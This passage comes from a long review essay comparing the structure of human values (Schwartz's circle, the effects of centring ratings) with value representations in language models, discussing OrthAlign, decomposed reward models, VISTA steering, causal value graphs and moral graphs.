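Each part responds to one pattern in the layer's input, *vᵢ*, and adds one pattern to its output, *uᵢ*, with strength σᵢ. Because Lin and colleagues restrict the update to rank 16, at most 16 parts have nonzero strength, which leaves most output directions unused. When they train the model on helpfulness, they project the updates onto some of these unused directions. If safety training had changed only the first two outputs of a five-output layer, helpfulness training could change only the other three.

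To decide how many unused directions to open up, they give some of them the average strength of the safety directions and measure how much of the safety reward survives. By default, they require at least two-thirds of it. In one test, the average reward fell from 3.72 at the original rank of 16 to 2.50 at rank 28. The added directions were all orthogonal to the safety update, so orthogonality alone didn't protect safety.

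Lin and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let *g* be a safety score that depends on the weights θ. For a small change Δ in the weights,

$$g(\theta+\Delta) \approx g(\theta) + \nabla g^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

where ∇*g* is the direction in which safety rises fastest and *H* is the curvature of the score. Suppose that ∇*g* lies entirely within the *k* directions of strongest curvature and that Δ is orthogonal to all of them. The middle term is then zero, and the last is at most ½λ‖Δ‖², where λ is the strongest curvature outside the protected directions.

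The theorem holds only for small changes, and the directions it protects can differ from those the algorithm protects, because the theorem uses the curvature of the safety score while the algorithm uses the singular vectors of a weight update. The theorem also assumes positive curvature, so its bound limits how much safety can rise. Limiting a loss would require negative curvature, as there is near a peak of the safety score. A second theorem limits how much repeated updates can amplify a layer's output, but this limit comes from capping the size of each update and doesn't require orthogonality.

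The experimental results are stronger than the theory. A version of Llama 3 trained with OrthAlign, first for harmlessness and then for helpfulness with the HelpSteer2 dataset, gave harmless answers to 93.8% of dangerous requests and was more helpful than the starting model in 65.7% of comparisons. These two scores average 79.8, against 73.0 for the best competitor. With truthfulness as a third goal, the averages were 76.0 and 70.1. Most of the advantage came from harmlessness, and two competitors scored slightly higher on helpfulness in the two-goal test. Adding the projection to three existing training methods raised harmlessness by 22 to 31 points and improved helpfulness.

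Lin and colleagues also reversed the training order, using a different helpfulness dataset, UltraFeedback.

| Training | Harmless answers (%) | Helpfulness wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| Helpfulness only | 38.5 | 77.2 |
| OrthAlign, harmlessness first | 88.1 | 71.1 |
| OrthAlign, helpfulness first | 92.7 | 61.9 |

Because the two averages are close, they conclude that the method is robust to training order. But the protection appears uneven when each value is scored separately. Harmlessness loses about 2 points when helpfulness training follows it, while helpfulness loses about 15 when harmlessness training follows. One possible reason is that refusing makes an answer less helpful, however the weights produce the refusal.

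The OrthAlign and Multi-Value Alignment experiments use at most three goals, and helpfulness and harmlessness aren't basic values in Schwartz's sense. The experiments therefore don't test values on opposite sides of his circle, such as tradition and stimulation. A better frontier also doesn't necessarily mean that values conflict less.

### When overlap helps

Both methods treat overlap between values as interference. Xu and colleagues measure overlap by the dot product of two values' gradients, the directions in which the training losses change fastest, and treat a large dot product as destructive. Lin and colleagues try to remove any non-zero overlap. But a positive dot product means a small step towards one value also improves the other.

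Suppose honesty improves fastest in the direction (1, 0.5) and fairness in the direction (1, −0.5). A small step along the fairness direction improves fairness by 1.25 units and honesty by 0.75. Removing the overlap with honesty gives the step (0.4, −0.8), which improves fairness by only 0.8 and leaves honesty unchanged.

The circle predicts many pairs like this, since neighbouring values support each other. A developer who wants good scores on every value should keep the helpful overlaps and remove only the harmful ones, but one who wants precise control may prefer to remove both. For example, achievement and power are neighbours on the circle, but someone who asks for a more ambitious assistant may not want a more domineering one.

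### Independent coordinates for preferences

Another way to get independence is to build it into the coordinates that describe people's preferences. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this with Decomposed Reward Models in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. An ordinary reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers and computes a single score as their weighted sum. The weights form a direction that represents what people prefer on average.

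Luo and colleagues look for many such directions. For each of about 550,000 pairs of answers, they subtract the numbers for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Each direction becomes a separate scoring rule. A new user compares a few pairs of answers, and the method gives more weight to the rules that predict the user's choices.

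In a test of five preferences, such as humour and scientific rigour, a small reward model based on Gemma-2B scored 71.4% with a single scoring rule and 90.0% with a weighted combination of 100 rules, using only five comparisons. This supports the hope that a few dimensions can make preferences learnable from little data. However, performance was unstable with only three comparisons.

The experiment gives less support to orthogonality itself. One hundred random directions reached 84.8% on the same test, so most of the gain came from having many directions to choose from. Principal components worked better than random directions, but random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space are already nearly orthogonal, so the comparison can't show whether orthogonal directions work better than overlapping ones.

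The directions also don't correspond to separate preferences, even though they are at right angles to one another. In the Gemma model, one direction was the best predictor of humour and tied for best on user-friendliness, while another was the best predictor of both storytelling and linguistic creativity. When Luo and colleagues compared each preference's weights on the directions, storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with both humour and linguistic creativity, and at −0.35 with scientific rigour.

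### Independent coordinates for people

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to whole people. Its system uses a person's survey answers to place them in a 32-dimensional space. It represents their position as a bell-shaped probability distribution, with an average and an uncertainty for each coordinate. A second network turns the average position into a steering vector, which the system adds at layer 10 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

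Two design choices favour independent coordinates. During training, a penalty pulls each person's cloud towards a standard Gaussian, a distribution in which every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and none of them correlate. The cloud also has a diagonal covariance, which means that the system treats errors in different coordinates as independent. But neither choice makes a coordinate correspond to a value such as tradition. A standard Gaussian has the same shape in every direction, so pulling the clouds towards it doesn't align the axes with values that people can name. Of the three sizes that Xu, Adams and colleagues tried, 32 dimensions was the only one at which every training run converged, so the number isn't a discovery about values either.

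The researchers tested VISTA on 5,652 participants in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey in the United States and Britain. Each had responded to about 130 of 226 statements on subjects such as religion, immigration and science. They hid some of each person's answers and had VISTA predict them. The table shows its accuracy for 848 people who were not in the training data. Contested statements are those that divided the training group more evenly.

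| Method | All statements (%) | Contested statements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Value model alone, average person's position | 72.7 | 58.7 |
| Value model alone, own position | 78.9 | 71.1 |
| Steered language model, average person's position | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Steered language model, own position | 64.9 | 55.5 |
| Language model with the person's answers in the prompt | 62.3 | 55.2 |

Knowing the person's own position adds 6.2 points when the value model makes the predictions, but only 1.6 points when a steered language model makes them. The 32 coordinates evidently contain much more information about people than the language model uses when steered. Steering still works better overall than putting the answers in the prompt, though the two are nearly equal on contested statements. When a person disagreed with the majority, the steered model predicted their answer correctly only 40.7% of the time,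 but this was 6.4 points better than when it was steered with the average person's position.

Xu, Adams and colleagues then looked for the main direction in which steering vectors differ between people. This direction mixes religiosity, traditional morality and support for restricting immigration, so moving a model along it changes its answers on all of these topics. The steered model's answers along this direction correlated at 0.73 with people's own hidden answers, which makes it useful for prediction, but it doesn't control any one value separately. To match a devout person who favours open borders, the model would need a further adjustment along another direction.

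This mixture is consistent with the standard Gaussian because the second network can turn independent coordinates into any combination that helps predict answers. In these two countries, religious belief and views on immigration are correlated.

VISTA's efficiency also depends on connections between attitudes. When the system could choose its questions, it stopped after an average of 8 out of 131 and kept 94% of the improvement it would have gained from asking them all. A standard adaptive test that places people on a single scale kept at most 42%. If every attitude were independent, the system would have to ask about each one. A builder who wants to learn a person's values quickly therefore has to use the population's correlations, even if the final model lets the person adjust each value separately.

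### When should two values be orthogonal?

The best-known theoretical argument for orthogonality comes from work on words. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays the same. Language and gender are separable because all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both changes.

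Park and colleagues argue that separable concepts should be orthogonal, but they first have to decide how to measure angles. A language model chooses its next word by taking the dot product of a vector for the context, λ, and a vector for each possible word, γ. Suppose we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix *A* and every context vector by the inverse transpose of *A*. Every dot product stays the same, and so does every prediction, but the angles between word vectors change. For example, the matrix

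$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

leaves (1, 0) where it is but moves (0, 1) to (1, 1). Two directions with a cosine of 0 now have a cosine of 0.71, in a model that behaves in exactly the same way. The ordinary cosine between two word directions is therefore partly an accident of how training happened to arrange the space.

To remove this ambiguity, Park and colleagues define a causal inner product, a replacement for the dot product that makes separable concepts orthogonal:

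$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \gamma'$$

In effect, this stretches the space until the model's vocabulary is equally spread out in every direction, then measures angles as usual. The formula assumes that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing one concept tells us almost nothing about a separable one. For instance, knowing that the word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption need not hold for ordinary text, where French passages might be mostly about men.

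So orthogonality is partly a matter of definition here, but the definition leads to testable predictions. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 and found that most pairs were nearly orthogonal under the new measure, while related concepts, such as different pairs of languages, overlapped. As predicted, steering the model from male to female made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but didn't make "King" more likely relative to "king".

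The near-right angles are weaker evidence than the steering, because unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues make this objection to later work that extends the theory to categories and hierarchies of concepts. They get similar results from random data.

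Values seem to pass the test of separability in one sense. A text can express both tradition and stimulation, as a description of an old and dangerous village festival might, or either one alone, or neither. Their negative correlation in surveys doesn't rule out any of these combinations, just as French can be used to write about women even if most texts in a French collection are about men. This is the best theoretical reason to separate values that usually conflict. But such correlations also suggest a danger in extracting value directions from ordinary text. As Park and colleagues point out, a probe trained to recognise one concept can pick up others that accompany it in the data.

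Park and colleagues' mathematics is harder to apply to values. Their theory defines a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that even truthfulness has no such pairs. The theory also covers only the final step, in which the model chooses a word, and leaves the intermediate layers and the model's weights to future work. But steering vectors for values usually act in the middle layers, and Multi-Value Alignment and OrthAlign separate changes to the weights. Even if two values are causally separable, the theory doesn't imply that their steering vectors or weight changes should be orthogonal.

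Values can also fail the test of separability. The model can raise one value without changing the others if the directions represent how strongly a text expresses each value, but not if they represent priorities, because priorities are relative. Suppose a person rates ten values and then raises the rating of benevolence by one point. After centring, benevolence is 0.9 points higher and each of the other nine is 0.1 points lower. The change to each of the other values is small, but no training method can remove it.

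## The case for imposing neither: relations learned from each model or situation

Assuming either a circle or independence fixes how values relate before anyone examines the model that will use them. A developer could instead measure the relations in each model and accept the result. Those relations may differ from the ones found in people. Schwartz traces conflicts between values to the consequences of acting on them, but a language model has no family or career for those consequences to affect. It learned its values from text and later training, and values that compete in a human life need not compete inside a network.

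### A causal graph of values

Yipeng Kang and colleagues took this approach with two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT, in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* They looked for a causal graph, in which an arrow from one value to another means that changing the first changes the second.

Their questions came from *ValueBench* (2024), which adapts existing psychological questionnaires for language models. They kept the 17 values that had more than 20 questions each, including achievement and empathy, but also "breadth of interest", "social cynicism" and "anxiety disorder", which few people would call values. The model answered questions such as "Should I hang around doing nothing?" with a short thought and a yes or no. Each answer scored +1 if it supported the value, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was uncertain, and the average was the model's score on that value.

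One model gives only one set of scores, so Kang and colleagues had to create variation. They wrote 125 roles, each with a name, gender, job and personality type (Molly Lopez, for example, is an energy manager), and set aside 25 of them for testing. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features out of thousands. They took the 25 features that responded most strongly to the words "your values" in the prompt and amplified them one at a time by a factor of 100. Pairing each of the 100 training roles and one empty role with each of the 25 features gave 2,525 sets of scores.

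The Peter-Clark algorithm then turned the scores into a graph. It starts with a line between every pair of values and deletes a line if the two values are independent once some of the others are held constant. Suppose anxiety makes a model avoid uncertainty, and avoiding uncertainty makes it more religious. Anxiety and religiosity will correlate, but the correlation disappears among runs with the same level of uncertainty avoidance, so the algorithm deletes the line between them.

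The algorithm infers the directions of the arrows from a different pattern. If resilience and organisation are unrelated but each raises achievement, they become correlated when achievement is held constant, because a run with high achievement despite low resilience probably has high organisation. The algorithm then points both arrows at achievement. It can't orient every line this way, since some graphs with different arrows imply the same correlations.

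Kang and colleagues tested the graph on the 25 unused roles and on held-out questions. Whenever steering changed a value, they counted how often the values downstream of it in the graph also changed, and how often other values did. They compared the result with a reference graph that GPT-4o drew, guided by Schwartz's theory.

| Model and steering method | Learned graph: downstream values | Learned graph: other values | Reference graph: downstream values | Reference graph: other values |
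|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompts | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama, role prompts | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama, features | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The learned graph helps predict which values will change, especially for Llama with feature steering, where downstream values changed 74% of the time and the others 46%. In every row, the values that the reference graph predicted would change did so less often than the ones it predicted would stay the same.

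However, this is only an indirect test of Schwartz's theory. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 17 names and asked for as many causal links as possible, based on theories like Schwartz's and on common sense. Achievement is the only one of the 17 that shares a name with one of his ten values, and his circle has no causal arrows. The result mostly counts against the causal links GPT-4o proposed. Gemma and Llama did no better when they generated graphs of their own values.

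About half of the values that the learned graph predicted would stay the same changed anyway. Kang and colleagues attribute this to steering, which often affects several values directly. Role prompts moved an average of 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while features moved only 4.3 and 4.2. These direct effects also cast doubt on the graph's arrows, because the standard Peter-Clark algorithm assumes that no factor outside the graph drives two of the values in it. A role that moves 14 values at once is such a factor, so an arrow from empathy to understanding may only mean that the same roles raise both.

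The scoring is also generous, because a change in either direction counts. Some values may change easily whichever value is steered, and a graph whose arrows mostly point to those values would score well without capturing any particular relation. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found that the size of a side effect depends mainly on which behaviour is affected, and much less on which one is steered. A harder test would be whether the causal graph scores better than a list of the values that change most often.

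### What an arrow adds to an angle

The cosine between *a* and *b* equals the cosine between *b* and *a*, so any prediction based on angles alone must be the same in both directions. An arrow can run in just one direction. For example, anxiety might make a model avoid uncertainty even if telling it to avoid uncertainty doesn't make it anxious.

Such asymmetries are common, at least among behaviours like thoroughness and conciseness. Ong and colleagues steered about 50 behaviours in each of three models and measured the effects on 67. Among pairs in which steering each behaviour had a statistically significant effect on the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Even the best of several measures of similarity between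 steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

One explanation is that a model can represent a behaviour differently when producing it and when registering it. Ong and colleagues use one vector, *vᵢ*, to steer towards behaviour *i*, and another, *rⱼ*, to detect behaviour *j* a few layers later. A matrix *W* describes how a change travels between those layers. The predicted side effect is

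$$\hat{M}_{ij} = \langle W v_i, r_j \rangle$$

Swapping *i* and *j* changes both vectors, so the two predictions can differ, even in sign. The method needs only about 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary outputs from each model. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common sign was right 50% to 58% of the time.

A causal graph can also show that one value affects another through a third. If anxiety affects religiosity only through uncertainty avoidance, a developer who holds uncertainty avoidance steady can make the model less anxious without changing its religiosity. But the Peter-Clark algorithm doesn't allow loops, so its graph could not represent thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure affecting each other. Representing mutual effects requires a full table of effects in both directions.

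### Letting models supply the values

Kang and colleagues learned the relations between values but took the values themselves from human questionnaires. Other researchers have derived the values from models' own language. They rely on the lexical hypothesis, long used in personality research, which holds that a group develops words for whatever matters to it.

*Beyond Human Norms* (Biedma, Yi and colleagues, 2024) used a method called ValueLex to ask more than 30 models for the words that best describe their values. The study also varied the settings that control how random a model's output is, giving 525 "respondents" that produced 43,884 words, 197 of them distinct. Factor analysis grouped words that tended to appear in the same answers, clustering refined the groups by meaning, and GPT-4 named them. The three resulting dimensions were competence (words such as "accuracy" and "efficiency"),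 character ("empathy", "kindness") and integrity ("fairness", "transparency"). *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025), a platform for evaluating models, has since adopted these dimensions.

Biedma and colleagues see some overlap with Schwartz, for instance between character and benevolence. But they conclude that these dimensions "do not inherently conflict", unlike opposite values on the circle. They also ran the procedure on models trained only to predict text, with no assistant training. It produced 564 distinct words and four dimensions that resemble Schwartz's higher-order values. Biedma and colleagues infer that assistant training replaces a human-like system with a more specialised one.

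The claim about conflict is hard to accept on this evidence. A model can list both accuracy and kindness as values even if they conflict, because the conflict would show only in an answer that has to give up some of one for the other. The list may also reflect what companies train their assistants to say about themselves.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, infer models' values from what the models write instead of asking about them directly. They collected texts that models had written, then used one language model to pick out statements that reveal values and another to name those values. Removing near-duplicates left 123 values. They wrote a request for advice about each value and put all 123 requests to 33 models under 21 prompts, counting each of the 693 pairings of model and prompt as a respondent.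 After scoring the answers, they used principal component analysis to reduce the values to five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

This time, risk-taking conflicts with other factors. It correlates negatively with social responsibility, rule-following and rationality, and it landed opposite rule-following when Ye and colleagues fitted the five factors to a circle. Risk-taking looks much like Schwartz's openness to change. It correlates at 0.60 with self-direction and 0.58 with stimulation, but at −0.78 with security and −0.72 with conformity. Rationality is the factor least like Schwartz's ten values, and its highest correlation with any of them is 0.47.

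But Schwartz's theory had already shaped the data. Of the 21 prompts, 20 told the model what to desire, and 19 of those correspond to the 19 values in his refined theory. A contrast between risk-taking and rule-following is expected when one respondent is told to desire an exciting life and another is told to desire obeying all rules and laws. The circle that Ye and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that models have one without such instructions.

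The five factors did not fit the models' answers well, but they fit better than Schwartz's values did on most measures. They scored 0.68 on the comparative fit index, against 0.56 for the four higher-order values and 0.23 for the ten basic values. Researchers usually look for at least 0.90. The comparison also puts Schwartz's values at a disadvantage, because Ye and colleagues assigned their 123 values to his categories by similarity of meaning instead of using his questionnaire.

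### When the same word names different values

A more radical objection is that even one model or one person has no fixed set of relations, because what a value is depends on the situation. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) argues that words such as "freedom" give too little guidance on how to act. In a talk of the same title, the speaker describes different ways of being honest. One person attends to the limits of their evidence, another to how the listener might misread their words, and a third to whether they can fully stand behind what they are saying. A single direction for "honesty" in a value space averages these together, and its angle to "kindness" may be wrong for all of them.

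Klingefjord and colleagues define a value by what a person attends to when choosing, excluding anything that matters only as a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the intimacy expresses a value. They had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans about how a chatbot should answer one of three difficult questions, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about abortion. Each interview produced a "values card" that lists what the person attends to.

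They then built a "moral graph". GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one card's value to another's, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. If most agreed, the graph gained an arrow between the two cards, labelled with a context such as "when advising someone in distress". Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the cards for each context using PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, which gives more weight to arrows from highly ranked cards. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Of the participants, 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place.

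These arrows record which value people judge wiser in a context, whereas those of Kang and colleagues predict what happens to one value when a model is pushed towards another. They also cover few of the 3,570 possible pairs among the 85 values. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) call for richer structures that include reasons, such as valuing honesty because it enables trust. Correlations and angles don't contain that information. But the paper describes the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

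### Why a shared map may still work

Much of the contextual objection concerns labels. If "honesty" covers several values, a map can give each its own point. Honesty as standing behind one's words might lie near self-direction, and honesty as care for the listener near benevolence. Schwartz similarly split self-direction into freedom of thought and freedom of action, and his values still formed a circle.

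Relations that change with the situation are harder for a map to represent. Honesty and kindness may conflict when a friend asks about her bad novel, but agree when she asks whether she should see a doctor about a lump. If each value is a fixed vector, the two have only one cosine, so the map can at best give their typical relation, which a model can use until it has more information about the case.

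The moral graph experiment itself suggests that values carry over between situations. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the others. This evidence is limited, because there were only three scenarios and software had already selected cards close in meaning to each person's own value. Even that selection, though, relied on distances in an embedding space, a global map of meanings that doesn't change with the context.

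There is also evidence from inside models. *BACH-V* (2026) tested whether probes, simple detectors applied to a model's activations, can detect a value in both abstract and concrete text. Texts about a value activated the matching probe more than the others, including when the test crossed from abstract to concrete. Steering also changed how models judged concrete cases, but had no significant effect in the purely abstract test.

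*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) offers more direct evidence on whether models share human relations among values. It reports steering 14 models along directions for five moral foundations, which are broad concerns in a theory of human morality. The steering shifted the models' answers on Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire in the ways that human research would predict, and it reproduced the human link between conservatism and the "binding" foundations, such as loyalty and authority. These results are hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' conclusion that models' value structures differ greatly from human ones. They also come from many more models than that conclusion does, and from a questionnaire designed to measure Schwartz's values.

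A shared map also lets researchers compare models with people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) places models and World Values Survey respondents in the same ten-dimensional space and sorts the people into five types. The rarest type, about 10.5% of respondents, scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. If every model had its own dimensions, researchers could not tell which type a model resembled.

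### What it costs to learn the relations

Learning relations takes a lot of data. In a community of 100 people, a true correlation of 0.2 could easily be measured as anything from 0 to 0.4, so the data may not be enough to tell whether two values support each other or are unrelated. Models can answer more questions than people, but the number of relations also grows quickly with the number of values. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 outputs per model, each scored on all 67 behaviours, to measure their table of effects. A developer would have to repeat at least part of this work whenever the model changed.

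The relations may also change with the prompt. Kang and colleagues compared how often each feature raised, lowered or preserved each value in training roles and in test roles. In Gemma, the average cosine between the two sets of proportions was between 0.75 and 0.94 for each feature. Proportions, like uncentred ratings, inflate the cosine. For example, a feature that always raises a value has a cosine of 0.58 with one that raises, lowers and preserves it equally often.

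Ye and colleagues compared models' scores on two sets of prompts and found an average correlation of 0.87, but for one version of Mistral-7B it was only 0.19. Their comparison measures the stability of each model's priorities, which can stay the same even if the relations among values change. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports that models use partly different neurons for values that a prompt assigns and for values they express without such a prompt. A graph learned from role prompts may therefore not describe the model without a role.

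Finally, a learned structure does not specify what the relations between values ought to be. New data can show that a graph describes a model badly, but not that the model's values are related in the wrong way. Suppose a model becomes less honest whenever someone steers it towards kindness. An accurate graph will include an arrow for that effect, and a developer who takes the graph as the standard will work around the problem instead of fixing it.

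Ye and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they criticise ValueLex. They applied its method, which counts how often words appear together, to words matched with Schwartz's values, and got correlations that mostly contradicted his circle. They took this as a sign that the method was faulty. It could equally mean that models' values aren't arranged in that circle. Building a value system from scratch was supposed to show whether they are.

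## Is the circle in the values or in the method?

Ye and colleagues judged a method of studying models against the human circle. This is reasonable only if the circle comes from people's values. But researchers transform the ratings before drawing most of their maps, and this processing could create some of the opposition between values.

### Ratings before and after centring

People who rate everything highly can make even opposite values correlate positively. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, compared raw and centred ratings in six samples, the largest of which had 54,673 participants in the 2012 European Social Survey. About 98% of the raw correlations among the ten basic values were positive, with an average of 0.27 and a minimum of −0.04, so the raw ratings show hardly any conflict between values.

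Schwartz argues that researchers should correct for how people use the rating scale, and that behaviour depends on the relative importance of values. A person who rates both wealth and loyalty 6 still has to choose between them when a friend asks for an expensive favour.

Borg and Bardi see a drawback to centring: it discards a person's mean rating, which may reflect how strongly values guide them overall. In the European sample, the mean rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself, but only 0.11 with religiosity. However, these results don't show that the mean measures anything about values, because people who tend to agree with whatever a survey offers will also agree that their life has a direction.

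Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, concluded from a simulation that both centred and raw scores can mislead. Centring tended to add bias when the values were positively related to begin with. Raw scores were biased when the shared component was large and the values were negatively related. Rudnev offers no general rule, since nobody knows in advance which case applies. Researchers can report both versions. *On being better than average in values* (2026) does this and finds very similar results.

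Centring makes the circle rounder. When Borg and Bardi forced the ten values onto a perfect circle, centred ratings fit better than raw ones in all six samples. In the European sample, the misfit fell from 0.101 to 0.045. But when they let the program place the values freely, the raw ratings also produced Schwartz's circle.

Unfolding, a method that places people and values on one map, with each person close to the values they rate highly, gave a similar result. Raw ratings needed three dimensions instead of two. For 69 British students, 97.4% of the variation in the values' positions lay in a single plane, where the values formed a circle in nearly the predicted order. The third dimension mostly reflected each person's mean rating. Centring therefore doesn't create the circle, but it changes the correlations in ways that are easy to misread.

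### The average that centring forces

Suppose a person has *k* centred scores. They add up to zero for everyone, so their sum doesn't vary between people. If all the scores have the same variance σ² and their average correlation is *r̄*, then

$$0 = \mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i\Big) = k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\,\bar{r}\,\sigma^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar{r} = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

The average correlation must be −0.33 for four scores, −0.11 for ten and −0.06 for nineteen, whatever people value.

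Suppose that the raw values are unrelated, each with variance *s*². Subtracting the person's mean leaves each score with a variance of *s*²(1 − 1/*k*) and gives each pair a covariance of −*s*²/*k*. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of −1/(*k* − 1) again, but this time for every pair. Ten independent values will therefore all appear to conflict slightly, with a correlation of about −0.11 between each pair.

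An evenly spaced circle has the same average but a different pattern. Its raw correlations are β₀ + β₁cos θ, with β₀ + β₁ = 1 if there is no random error. Centring removes β₀ and leaves a correlation of cos θ. The table shows this for ten values with β₀ = 0.7 and β₁ = 0.3.

| Steps apart on the circle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated values, centred | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
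| Circle, raw | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Circle, centred | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1.00 | −0.11 |

The evidence for a circle is therefore that correlations fall gradually from neighbouring values to opposite ones, a pattern that unrelated values lack. A negative correlation between centred values is not evidence of a circle. Its size is also a poor measure of conflict, since opposites that correlated at 0.40 before centring correlate at −1 afterwards. Centred correlations in real surveys are rarely as extreme as −1, because random error pulls them all towards −0.11.

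### The test applied to 104 countries

Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, provide the data for such a test. After centring each person's ratings, they computed the correlations among the four higher-order values in 376 samples from 104 countries, with 466,047 respondents. The table compares the average correlations with three ideal patterns. In the "single axis" pattern, people differ only in whether they favour personal values (openness and self-enhancement) or social ones (conservation and self-transcendence).

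| Pair | Unrelated values | Circle | Single axis | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness and conservation | −0.33 | −1 | −1 | −0.73 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | −0.33 | −1 | −1 | −0.56 |
| Openness and self-enhancement | −0.33 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Conservation and self-transcendence | −0.33 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Openness and self-transcendence | −0.33 | 0 | −1 | −0.41 |
| Conservation and self-enhancement | −0.33 | 0 | −1 | −0.41 |

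The three ideal patterns all average −0.33, and the observed correlations average −0.32, so only the differences between the rows can distinguish the patterns. Those differences rule out the pattern in which the values are unrelated. The two pairs that Schwartz places opposite each other have the most negative correlations. But on a regular circle, the other four pairs would all have the same correlation, and they clearly don't. Openness is closer to self-enhancement than to self-transcendence, and conservation is closer to self-transcendence than to self-enhancement.

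The observed pattern is a squashed circle. Centred profiles of four values can differ along three contrasts, each of which sets two values against the other two. If *r* is the average correlation within the pairs on each side, the contrast's share of the variation is (1 + *r*)/2. When the three shares are scaled to add up to 100%, the contrast between personal and social values accounts for about 53%, and the contrast between growth (openness and self-transcendence) and self-protection (conservation and self-enhancement) accounts for 29%.

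On a perfect circle, the personal–social and growth axes would each account for 50% of the variation. The remaining 18% comes from the contrast of openness and conservation with self-enhancement and self-transcendence, which should not exist on a circle. Random error would add equally to all three contrasts. If the 18% is entirely error, subtracting 18 points from each axis leaves the personal–social axis with about three times the variation of the growth axis.

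Most of the −0.41 correlation between openness and self-transcendence is what centring would produce for unrelated values, so Rudnev and colleagues go too far in concluding that the two are "consistently incongruent". The same applies to conservation and self-enhancement. The ranking of the pairs is more trustworthy, because it stayed much the same when Rudnev and colleagues repeated the analysis with uncentred ratings, even though almost all the correlations became positive, including those between opposites.

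### Maps that favour circles and tests that don't

Multidimensional scaling may itself favour the circle. Steinmetz and colleagues cite a 1998 demonstration of this bias by Hubert, Arabie and Meulman. The researcher's settings can add to it. Bilsky and Janik (2008), in *The structural organization of human values*, used raw correlations from the European Social Survey, so centring could not affect their maps. But they started the program with every item in its theoretical position. The program makes small improvements until it can find no more, so it may stop near where it began even if a different arrangement would fit better. Bilsky and Janik accept this because they want to know how well a map close to the theory can fit. All three German samples matched the theory perfectly, but a map from this procedure is weaker evidence than one from a random start.

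Formal tests support the theory less, and their results are mixed. Schwartz and Boehnke's test supported an irregular circle, but *A Test of the Quasi-Circumplex Structure of Human Values* (Perrinjaquet, Furrer and colleagues, 2007) found little support for one in a French and a Swiss sample. It used a similar factor model and a program that estimates each value's angle. The main problem was that some values overlapped too much for the survey to separate them.

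The short questionnaire in the European Social Survey has the same problem. *Operationalizing the theory of human values* (Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, 2013) discusses factor models in which neighbouring values correlate at close to 1 or even above it. A true correlation can't exceed 1, but an estimate can when a model corrects for measurement error and the items don't distinguish the values well enough. This counts against treating the ten values as separate, but less against the circle, which allows neighbours to blend.

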